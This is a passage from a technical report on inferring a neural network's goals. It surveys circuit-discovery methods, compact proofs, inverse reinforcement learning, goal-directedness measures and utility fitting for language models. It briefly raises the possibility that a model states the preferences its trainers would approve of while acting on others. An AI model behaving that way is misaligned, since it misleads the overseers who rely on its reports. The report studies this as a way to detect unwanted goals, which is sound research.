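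A cheaper approach is to estimate the effect of replacing an edge without actually doing it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use

estimated effect = (value on the altered prompt − value on the normal prompt) × slope

The slope is how quickly the model's measured performance changes with the edge's value. If an edge carries 2.0 on the normal prompt and 0.5 on the altered one, and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. A single backward pass, the calculation used to adjust weights in training, gives all the edges' slopes at once.

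Each prompt needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, and a backward pass costs about as much as two runs. A hundred prompts therefore cost the equivalent of 400 runs instead of 3.2 million. (Syed and colleagues describe ACDC's cost as growing exponentially with the number of components. Since it tests each edge once, the cost grows with the number of edges, which is at most roughly the square of the number of components.)

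The estimates are poor, however. On a small model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice too large. A straight line is a bad approximation when the effect levels off. Even so, on two of three tasks, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) later compared equal-sized circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG, a refined version of the gradient method. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's retained only 2–15%. The gradient method scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the edges it keeps may not connect to one another. Retained accuracy seems a more informative measure than agreement with hand-found circuits, which Conmy and colleagues admit are not fully reliable. Syed and colleagues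 themselves recommend using the gradient method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge an adjustable value between 0 and 1 and tunes all the values together by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. It needs extra memory but can handle edges that matter only in combination. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that matched the model's performance on one narrow logic task with about 0.04% of the edges, though that still leaves around 1,500 unlabelled edges to interpret.

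### Replacing experiments with statistics

All these methods need either experiments on the network or backward passes through it. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both with a method called CircuitLasso. They run the model once on each prompt, record its activations, and use regression to predict each activation from earlier ones. A penalty forces most of the regression's weights to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit. The cost of the regression is proportional to

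M × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

where M is the number of prompts, L is the number of places in the network where they record activations, d is the number of activations at each place, and ε is the error they allow in solving the regression. There are L(L − 1)/2 pairs of places, and d² possible connections between the two places in each pair.

The length of the prompts does not appear in the formula, because the researchers average the activations over each prompt first. The gradient method does take longer on longer prompts. When prompts are much shorter than d tokens, CircuitLasso is cheaper if they have more than

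L(L − 1) / (24 × S × (2 + f) × √ε)

tokens, where S is the number of layers and f is how many times wider the MLPs are than the main list of activations. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and f = 4. Recording at 24 places with ε = 0.0001 gives a threshold of about 32 tokens, and recording at 48 places raises it to about 131. These are rough guides, since the analysis ignores constant factors.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks using small transformers whose circuits were already known. The times are averages on a single A100 graphics processor.

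| Method | Time per task | Average number of wrong edges |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 16.3 seconds | 3.16 |
| EAP, the original gradient method | 33.7 seconds | 3.61 |
| EAP-IG | 49.1 seconds | 2.98 |

A version that also allowed curved relationships averaged slightly fewer errors (2.84) than the basic version but took 3.7 times as long. The methods' errors were mostly missing edges, which made up 81% of the basic version's errors.

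The advantage is larger on sparse autoencoder features. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107.4 seconds to find the features a classifier used to guess people's professions, while SHIFT, a method based on interventions, took 908.4 seconds. Neither time includes reading the features. Someone had to look through the 59 that CircuitLasso selected to find those related to gender. For a small circuit, this reading could easily take longer than the computation.

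Tracing features through a whole model takes much more computation than ranking them in one layer. For GPT-2 Small, Yin and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 features per layer. This gives about 1.07 billion possible connections between the features of two layers, more than eight times the number of parameters in the model.

CircuitLasso saves time by relying on correlations, which is a serious weakness for inferring goals. If the cheese is always in the corner, the features for cheese and corner rise and fall together, so regression can't reliably identify which one the network uses. An intervention could change one without changing the other. Yin and colleagues report a similar problem in GPT-2 Small, where their circuit linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. They warn against reading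 the weights as exact causal effects and describe the result as a map of the strongest dependencies. Such a map might help researchers choose which interventions to try.

### Building the dictionaries

The timings for sparse autoencoder features also leave out the time needed to train the autoencoders, because Yin and colleagues used ready-made ones. Training an autoencoder requires activations from a huge amount of text. GPT-2 Small produces 768 activations per layer for each token, so at two bytes per activation, a billion tokens' worth takes up about 1.5 terabytes for every layer. Larger models have more layers and more activations in each.

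Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders released in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The team stored about 22 petabytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of storage. Its autoencoders and related tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, over 20 times the roughly 44 billion parameters of the Gemma 3 models combined.

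Reuse can justify this much computation. Google DeepMind trained its dictionaries once, and anyone can now use them to ask as many questions as they like about the models they were trained on. The computation is harder to justify for a developer who wants to check a new model before release, since all of it would be for that one model. They might save some by adapting dictionaries from an earlier version, but if training had given the new model a new goal, the old dictionaries might lack the features needed to describe it.

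### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

A summary can take little compute because it is vague. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measured how much accuracy an explanation loses when it is shortened. It turned explanations of small transformers, which had learned to output the largest number in a short list, into mathematical proofs that each guaranteed a minimum accuracy for the transformer.

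The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every possible list and count the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers in each of four places, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the transformer. A shorter proof might show that the transformer attends most strongly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. This proof can cover many lists at once, without running the transformer on each one.

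Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 transformers. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network worked and generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. Proof length and strength of guarantee together are therefore a useful test of a summary, because a summary that is wrong about the mechanism should not lead to a proof that is both short and strong.

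The main obstacle was noise. Real weights never match a neat explanation perfectly, and a proof has to account for the difference. Suppose the difference consists of 100 terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum will usually be no more than about 1. But a proof can't assume they are unrelated, so it has to allow for a sum of 10 unless it includes a detailed analysis of the terms, which makes it longer. In a network with many layers, these allowances build up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

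In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input. This saves little computation because there are only 14,400 inputs. But earlier explanations of the same networks had produced no useful guarantee, which suggests they were missing something important.

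Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, for every input in a continuous region. They join a copy of the circuit to the network, feed both the same input, and use a program called a verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. The resulting circuits are much more robust than those found by testing sample inputs, which can stop matching the network after a minute change to the input. However, every step of the search requires a proof instead of a run of the network. They tested the approach on image networks commonly used to evaluate verifiers.

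Proving average accuracy may be the wrong aim when inferring a network's goals, because a network that is right 95% of the time could be pursuing a different goal in the other 5%. A proof about every input in a region would be more relevant, but an analyst would have to choose a region that includes the situations where an unwanted goal would show in the network's behavior.

### Whether a short summary exists

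Most objects have no short description, so no method can find one for them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. The maze network's parameters take up 112 million bits, and fewer than one in 2^56,000,000 of the strings of that length can be reduced to under half the size.

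Training starts from random weights but changes them to suit a task, so this argument is weaker than it would be if training chose weights at random. The resulting behaviour can have a short description even if the individual weights do not. For example, the transformers that Huang and colleagues reduced to three lines of code had up to about three million weights. A summary also doesn't need to reproduce every weight, since many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

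Lillicrap and Kording also object that a broadly capable system knows too many plain facts to have a short description. This objection is harder to answer because it concerns behaviour. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people may know megabytes about each. One megabyte per category would come to 30 gigabytes. But Lillicrap and Kording are sure only that the amount is more than a few bytes, and three bytes per category would come to 90 kilobytes. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show how long a summary would have to be.

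Temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions about a gas, even though nobody can list the position of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording don't think similar quantities can describe a brain or a network, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be different and carry traces of everything since birth. They expect any short description to perform badly on complicated tasks.

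They do accept that a rough description could be useful for some predictions, such as where a person's eyes will move. Goal extraction may need no more than that. "It is heading for the corner" is too little information to build a maze-solving network from, but it predicts where the mouse will end up. A network's goal could be easy to summarize, like the temperature of a gas, or hard to summarize, like the mass of facts about balloons. The goal of winning at chess is short to state, while a preference built from thousands of separate habits might have no description much shorter than a list of them.

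A short description can also exist but be impossible to find. Suppose somebody set a network's weights using a cryptographic random number generator seeded with a secret 256-bit key. The generator's code and the key would describe all the weights exactly, in perhaps a few thousand bits. But to anyone without the key the weights would look random, and there are 2^256 possible keys. Training doesn't deliberately hide anything in this way. Still, the example shows that arguments for the existence of short summaries, including the argument that training itself starts from short code, don't establish how much computation it takes to find them.

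### Estimating a property without a summary

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is pursuing an approach that may not require a human-readable summary. Its researchers want to calculate a particular property of a network, such as how often it would take a harmful action, directly from the weights, and they call the result a mechanistic estimate.

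The usual way to estimate such a property is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The typical error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. ARC aims to find a method that uses the weights to estimate the property at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

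For example, suppose a neuron has two independent inputs that each follow the standard bell curve. It multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, which takes one line of arithmetic to find. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to get within roughly 0.03.

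Deeper networks are harder because the outputs of one layer no longer follow a bell curve or stay independent, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. ARC's researchers therefore treat quantities as unrelated unless they have found a reason to think otherwise. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out this idea. In the earlier example of 100 leftover terms, this assumption gives a sum of about 1, while a proof has to allow for 10. The estimate is no longer guaranteed, but the allowances for error don't build up in the same way.

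A calculation from the weights could be useful even if it only matches sampling overall, because sampling works badly for rare events. If a network does something harmful once in a million inputs, a million runs have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. A calculation from the weights might detect that the harmful behavior is possible without finding an input that triggers it.

Evidence that this works on language models is limited so far. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on small transformers. Methods that extrapolated from the model's activations did better than plain sampling. But methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still, and these do not require understanding the network's internals.

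A mechanistic estimate would also be limited to the question an analyst had chosen. To estimate how often the maze agent goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, an analyst must already suspect that the corner matters. Such an estimate could test a suspected goal with little compute, but the analyst would need some other way to identify the goal to test.

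## Inferring a goal from the summary

An analyst who has a short, faithful summary of the maze agent still has to infer a goal from it. Most methods for doing this come from research on inferring goals from behaviour and were not designed for summaries. They are still useful, because a summary that predicts an agent's actions can be used in place of the agent.

### Working backwards from actions

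Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward, or a utility function, that would explain it. Many versions use Bayes' rule, which Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, writes for goals as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

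The last term is the goal's probability before anyone has seen the agent act. The term before it is the probability that an agent with this goal would act as the agent did. The analyst multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the cheese and the corner lie in opposite directions at four junctions. The mouse turns towards the corner at three of them and towards the cheese at one. The analyst initially treats the two goals as equally likely and assumes that a mouse turns towards its goal 80% of the time. A corner-seeking mouse would make these turns with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a cheese-seeking mouse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. The corner is therefore 16 times as likely as the cheese to be the mouse's goal, which gives it a probability of 94%.

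The 80% figure is an assumption about the mouse's planner. If the analyst instead assumed that the mouse turned towards its goal only 20% of the time, the two probabilities would swap, and the probability that the cheese is the goal would be 94%.

A common assumption is that agents are noisily rational:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

With β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. If moving towards the goal is worth 1 and moving away is worth −1, the 80% in the example corresponds to a β of about 0.69. This formula treats mistakes as random. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) points out that people make the same mistakes repeatedly, which makes the inference inaccurate.

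### Why simplicity does not settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. A pair fits an agent if it produces the agent's policy. Suppose the mouse comes to a junction with cheese on the left and nothing on the right, and goes left. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
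| Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Ignores the reward and goes left | Anything | Anything | Left |

In the top row the mouse likes cheese, in the middle row it hates cheese and is terrible at avoiding it, and in the bottom row its likes don't affect what it does. An analyst couldn't determine which row is correct even by learning what the mouse would do in every possible maze, because for any reward, some planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

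Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not solve this problem. Suppose the shortest program for the mouse's policy is 1,000 bits long. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. But some useless pairs come very close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that contains the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and its planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Either pair needs only the 1,000-bit policy and a little extra code. Putting a minus sign in front of both the agent's real reward and its real planner also gives a pair that fits equally well and is almost as simple, but has the opposite reward.

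For people, the true pair is probably longer than the useless ones, because it also has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of each such effect. Mindermann and Armstrong argue informally that the true pair is longer, but they do not prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one that represents the true pair with a single character.

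The argument about human mistakes may not carry over to trained networks. If the shortest program for a network's policy consists of a planner and a reward, the true pair is about as short as the useless ones, so length alone still can't distinguish it from them.

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward could serve a person badly. Whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the result fall short of the best achievable by at least half as much as in the worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring a reward requires what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Ku's requirement that a decision algorithm be rational is one such assumption, and so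 is the score g's treatment of competence as evidence of a goal.

### What the summary adds

The proof applies to an observer who knows only the agent's policy. A summary also describes how the network produces that policy. If it identifies the planner and the goal as separate parts, it might seem to remove the ambiguity completely.

Suppose that, according to the summary, the network uses the cheese's location to compute a number for each direction, 1 for left and 0 for right, and takes the direction with the higher number. An analyst can swap the two numbers inside the network. If the mouse then goes right, its planner uses the numbers. The analyst can also change the cheese's location in the network's activations without changing the picture of the maze. If the numbers change to match the new location, they are more than a list of the moves the mouse was going to make anyway. Someone who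 could only watch the mouse could not run either experiment. Together, the experiments rule out the useless pairs that the preference for simplicity failed to exclude.

Interventions do not rule out the perverse planner. One could call the two numbers penalties and say the planner seeks the largest penalty, and the circuit would still respond the same way to every intervention. This description is excluded only by the convention that a goal is the ranking by which a system selects its actions, since the mouse selects cheese. The choice of convention does not affect predictions of the mouse's behavior, but it would matter to somebody who extracted the reward and gave it to a better planner, because the reversed reward would send that planner away from the cheese.

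Systematic mistakes make the goal harder to infer. A summary might read "score each path by how close it gets to the cheese, subtract 2 if it crosses a red tile, and take the best". The penalty could be part of the goal, meaning that the mouse dislikes red tiles, or a flaw in its planner, like a fear of flying in somebody who wants to travel. The summary shows exactly where the penalty enters the calculation, but not which of these it is. One could train the network further and see whether the penalty disappears as its planning improves, though training might also change the goal.

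All this assumes that the network has a planner and a goal that can be described separately. In a system like Stockfish, whose shortcuts are specific to winning at chess, the planner contains much of the information about the goal. The case for summarising first is therefore weaker. A summary allows experiments that resolve most of an ambiguity that behaviour alone could never resolve, but inferring the goal still requires a convention about what counts as a mistake. The argument is also untested, since none of the programs that researchers have extracted from small networks has a separate planner and goal.

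### Mistaken beliefs

A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be avoiding it, or may want it and be wrong about where it is. An analyst who infers the mouse's goal from its path and an accurate map of the maze will get the second case wrong. The analyst therefore needs the agent's own world model as well as its policy.

In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that for some agents the world model can be recovered from the policy alone. The agents must be able to pursue many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals, and be reasonably good at achieving them. Suppose such an agent can choose between two ways to succeed, either a door opening at most 30 times in 100 attempts or the door opening more than 30 times. A competent agent will commit to the likelier one, which reveals whether it expects the door to open more than about 30% of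 the time. Repeating the choice with other numbers in place of 30 narrows down its estimate.

If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ measures how far its success rate falls below the best possible, with 0 for a perfect agent. For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201. The guarantee does not cover agents that aim only at the next time step, because they don't need a world model. In an experiment, the method recovered an accurate world model even from an agent that failed completely at some goals.

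Richens and colleagues point out that this completes a set of three problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy, and their method derives a world model from a policy and known goals. Their method could therefore supply the world model that goal inference needs, but only for a system that accepts goals from outside, such as an assistant that follows instructions. An analyst can't give the maze agent a new goal by asking, so they would have to find its world model in its internals.

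### Whether there is a goal to find

Inverse reinforcement learning always returns some reward, even for a stone. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. An agent acts to achieve a goal, while a device simply maps inputs to outputs. If the two are equally likely at first,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

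They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. A device chooses its move from its last move and what is directly in front of it, which allows about 3 × 10^14 different rules. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the path, so lower is better.

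| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The slow route to the balloon is still strong evidence of a goal, because the balloon was hard to reach. When the triangle switched from one balloon to another halfway, the agent explanation was the better one only after the researchers allowed for changes of goal. Langosco and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the agent that walked to where its target used to be.

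The result depends on the list of goals. Here the only things an agent could want were balloons, so running in circles could never count as a goal. The result also depends on how each explanation is penalized. A sufficiently general device can contain a planner, so if computing time isn't penalized, any agent can also be described as a device, with a slightly longer description. Orseau and colleagues can penalize computing time, but then agents may have an unfair advantage, because the agent explanation includes planning without a penalty. To compensate, they suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily.

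A system can also look like an agent without doing any planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network's mechanism takes a long list of weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. That brevity is a good reason to use the goal to predict the network's moves, but it is no evidence that any part of the network represents winning.

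MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour compared with random guessing. They take the noisily rational agents for a given utility function, choose the β that predicts the system's actions best, and calculate

MEG = average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1 / number of available actions)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. "Maximum entropy" refers to the agents it uses, which are as random as possible for a given level of success. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

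A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the researchers allow β to be negative, which again allows for the perverse planner. They note that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance.

In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the true one. An agent had to reach a goal area on a grid without falling off a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach and so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the area, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching just those squares. An analyst who trusted the best fit would wrongly think the agent cared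 about only part of the area, when reaching any square in it would have met the true goal.

The score can also confuse means with ends. If an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that opens a door to get cheese may seem to want the door open at least as much as it wants the cheese.

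The score depends most on which variables the analyst measures. An agent with no randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model against its own text would reveal nothing. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might show which variables to use, and they hope to apply the measure to a network's hidden states. A summary could help by listing what the network keeps track of.

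Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure treats everything outside the agent as passive. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, one may step away from it as a bluff. To judge that move, an analyst has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Language models that negotiate with people or other models raise the same difficulty.

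### How hard the inference is

All these methods require predicting how an agent would behave under each candidate goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a 2024 paper on inferring goals when the possibilities are endless, notes that this means simulating the agent's plans for every goal, which is hard because planning is hard. If the summary includes the agent's planner, an analyst could run it on each candidate goal, which would be more accurate than inventing a planner but not necessarily faster.

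The number of candidate goals can also make inference intractable. Blokpoel studied a psychological model in which people watch a dot move through a maze and infer where it is going. The original versions of the model allow one fixed goal, a goal that changes over time, or a goal with sub-goals, and all of them are fast to compute. But people often have several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a boy turns down a sour apple and keeps searching until he finds a chocolate bar, and his mother infers that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. When the model allows any combination of goals, finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. Approximating the most probable explanation is also intractable in general.

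Restricting the problem can make it manageable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the computing time grows explosively with one particular quantity but modestly with everything else. If that quantity is small, even a very large problem is feasible. For example, the quantity could be the number of candidate goals when an analyst checks every combination of them against a million observed actions.

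| Candidate goals | Combinations | Checks against a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 billion |
| 40 | about 10^12 | about 10^18 |

An ordinary computer can easily handle the first two rows, but the last would take about 30,000 years at a million checks a second. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of analysis to investigate how people infer goals so quickly.

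This strengthens the case for summarising first, because a summary might reduce the number of candidate goals. If the maze agent's summary mentions only the cheese, the corner and the walls, there are few combinations to try. But a shorter list helps only if it is complete, because an analyst who considers five goals will always find that one of them, or some combination, fits best, even if the network is pursuing a sixth.

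### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

A language model can answer questions, so researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes and skip the summary altogether. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for patterns in such choices across many scenarios, to find out whether a model's stated preferences fit a consistent utility function. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their approach, explains that they used a Thurstonian model. In this kind of model, the utility of each outcome varies a little from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

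P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A has a mean utility of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time.

The Thurstonian model could have fitted poorly, because it has only 200 adjustable numbers to account for preferences across the 4,950 pairs that 100 outcomes form. It cannot fit a language model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that the Thurstonian model fitted larger language models better, and they take this as evidence that coherent values emerge as language models become more capable. They argue that developers should study and shape these values directly, since adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough.

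There is good evidence that larger models answer more consistently, but this is much weaker evidence that they have goals, because the only action here is giving an answer. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what a thoughtful person would say, and still not act on that ranking when booking flights or writing code. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, an honest planner with one set of preferences and a planner that says whatever its trainers would approve of can produce the same answers. One could test whether the fitted utilities are goals by checking whether they predict what the model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences.

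Inverse reinforcement learning on a language model would use what the model writes in ordinary conversations. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the probability of a reply from P₀ to P, and assume that it struck the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. The reward then follows directly:

reward = (1/β) × ln(P / P₀) + a constant for each prompt

With β = 1, a reply whose probability rose from 1% to 4% gets a reward of 1.39, and one whose probability fell from 4% to 1% gets −1.39, before adding the constant. These rewards are exact, but they contain no more information than the probabilities themselves. The result is close to the useless pair that rewards an agent for whatever it does.

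To learn anything about the reward, an analyst has to restrict it to a simple function of a few features, such as how polite, accurate and long a reply is, and estimate a weight for each, as standard maximum-entropy methods do. The result depends on which features the analyst chooses. If the model's goal involves a feature that isn't on the list, the model will seem to be pursuing whichever listed feature correlates with it. Features found inside the model might be a better basis than features that seem natural to a person, but much of what a model represents is unrelated to its goals.

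### Doubts about what a goal is

So far, this report has treated a goal as something that can be written as a utility function. Richard Ngo, in the 2026 post *On Goal-Models*, argues that intelligent agents may instead have goal-models, which represent how an agent wants the world to be in the same way that a world model represents how the world is. An architect with a great cathedral in mind may be unable to score every other cathedral, or to say what chance of building one would be worth a smaller chance of building another, but can still work towards the ideal. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target checks and corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

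Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing exactly what a world model is. But the idea suggests one way goal extraction could go wrong. If a network represents only one outcome in detail, and a method assigns a number to every outcome, most of those numbers will reflect the method rather than the network.

A commenter compared a utility function to a table of a program's outputs, and a goal-model to the program itself. One can sometimes derive the table from the program, at least for a limited range of situations. The program contains more information, such as how the parts of a goal depend on one another. Those dependencies would matter if the agent discovered that something it valued did not exist. On this view, fitting utilities to choices can at best recover part of the table, while a summary of the network's internals might recover some of the program.

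Another commenter described decision transformers, networks that learn to predict the actions in recorded games. To make one play well, a user tells it that the player goes on to win and has it predict the next move. It plays decently without a utility function or a reward, but does not reliably pick the move most likely to win. A correct summary might be "do what a winning player would probably do here". That summary mentions winning, but the network does not quite choose moves for their chance of winning. Summaries of language models could be ambiguous in the same way, since these models also begin by learning to predict what people write.

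Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal has to be inside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it registers only that it is looking for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies in its surroundings. They also cite a study of real mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. They argue that an animal may not need to represent a goal to reach it.

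A summary of such a system might contain "three turns done, one to go" but no destination. An analyst would find no stored target in it, but might still be able to infer the goal by running the summary forward from many starting points and seeing where the system ends up. To connect "something yellow" with cheese, the analyst would also need a description of the environment, just as inferring a thermostat's goal requires knowing whether its switch runs a heater or an air conditioner.

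Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents' behaviour develops in realistic simulations than attribute goals to them. They acknowledge that the quality of the results would depend on how closely the simulation matches the situations the agents later face. Someone still has to guess which situations matter, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the cheese.

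## When a summary preserves the goal

A summary of a network can be short, readable and nearly always right about what the network does next, and still lead an analyst to infer the wrong goal. Research on explaining networks suggests several conditions a summary should meet to avoid this. Most of that research concerns explanations in general, and nobody has shown that a summary that meets all the conditions must preserve the goal.

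### Matching effects of interventions

A summary should correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the network's internals. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory of causal abstraction into an experimental test of this.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. One possible summary is that it adds the first two numbers, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds the third. To test this, an analyst runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at that location. The analyst then runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations there with the recorded ones, which is called an interchange intervention. If the summary is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds 3, and the output is 12 instead of 6.

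A single swap can be misleading, and this one is, because the output would also be 12 if the location held the sum of the last two numbers, or of the first and third. Recording the activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish the possibilities.

| What the location holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 |
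| Second + third | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 |
| First + third | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| First only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs to swap between. If the network gives the output that the summary predicts for every pair, and passes the same test at the location that holds the third number, the summary is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely match a summary this well, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy:

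accuracy = swaps where the network gives the predicted output / all swaps tested

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this accuracy to measure approximate matches. In the addition example, if the location actually held the sum of the last two numbers, the summary "first + second" would still be right on 6.7% of swaps by chance. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, ran a similar test, and found that simple summaries of this kind were only partly faithful.

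Geiger and colleagues applied their method to a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It answered 88% of a difficult test correctly. The researchers wrote down a logical procedure for the task and, for each step, looked for the largest subset of 1,000 examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. Nearly every step matched BERT on a substantial subset. The subsets were much smaller for a weaker network that answered only 46% correctly.

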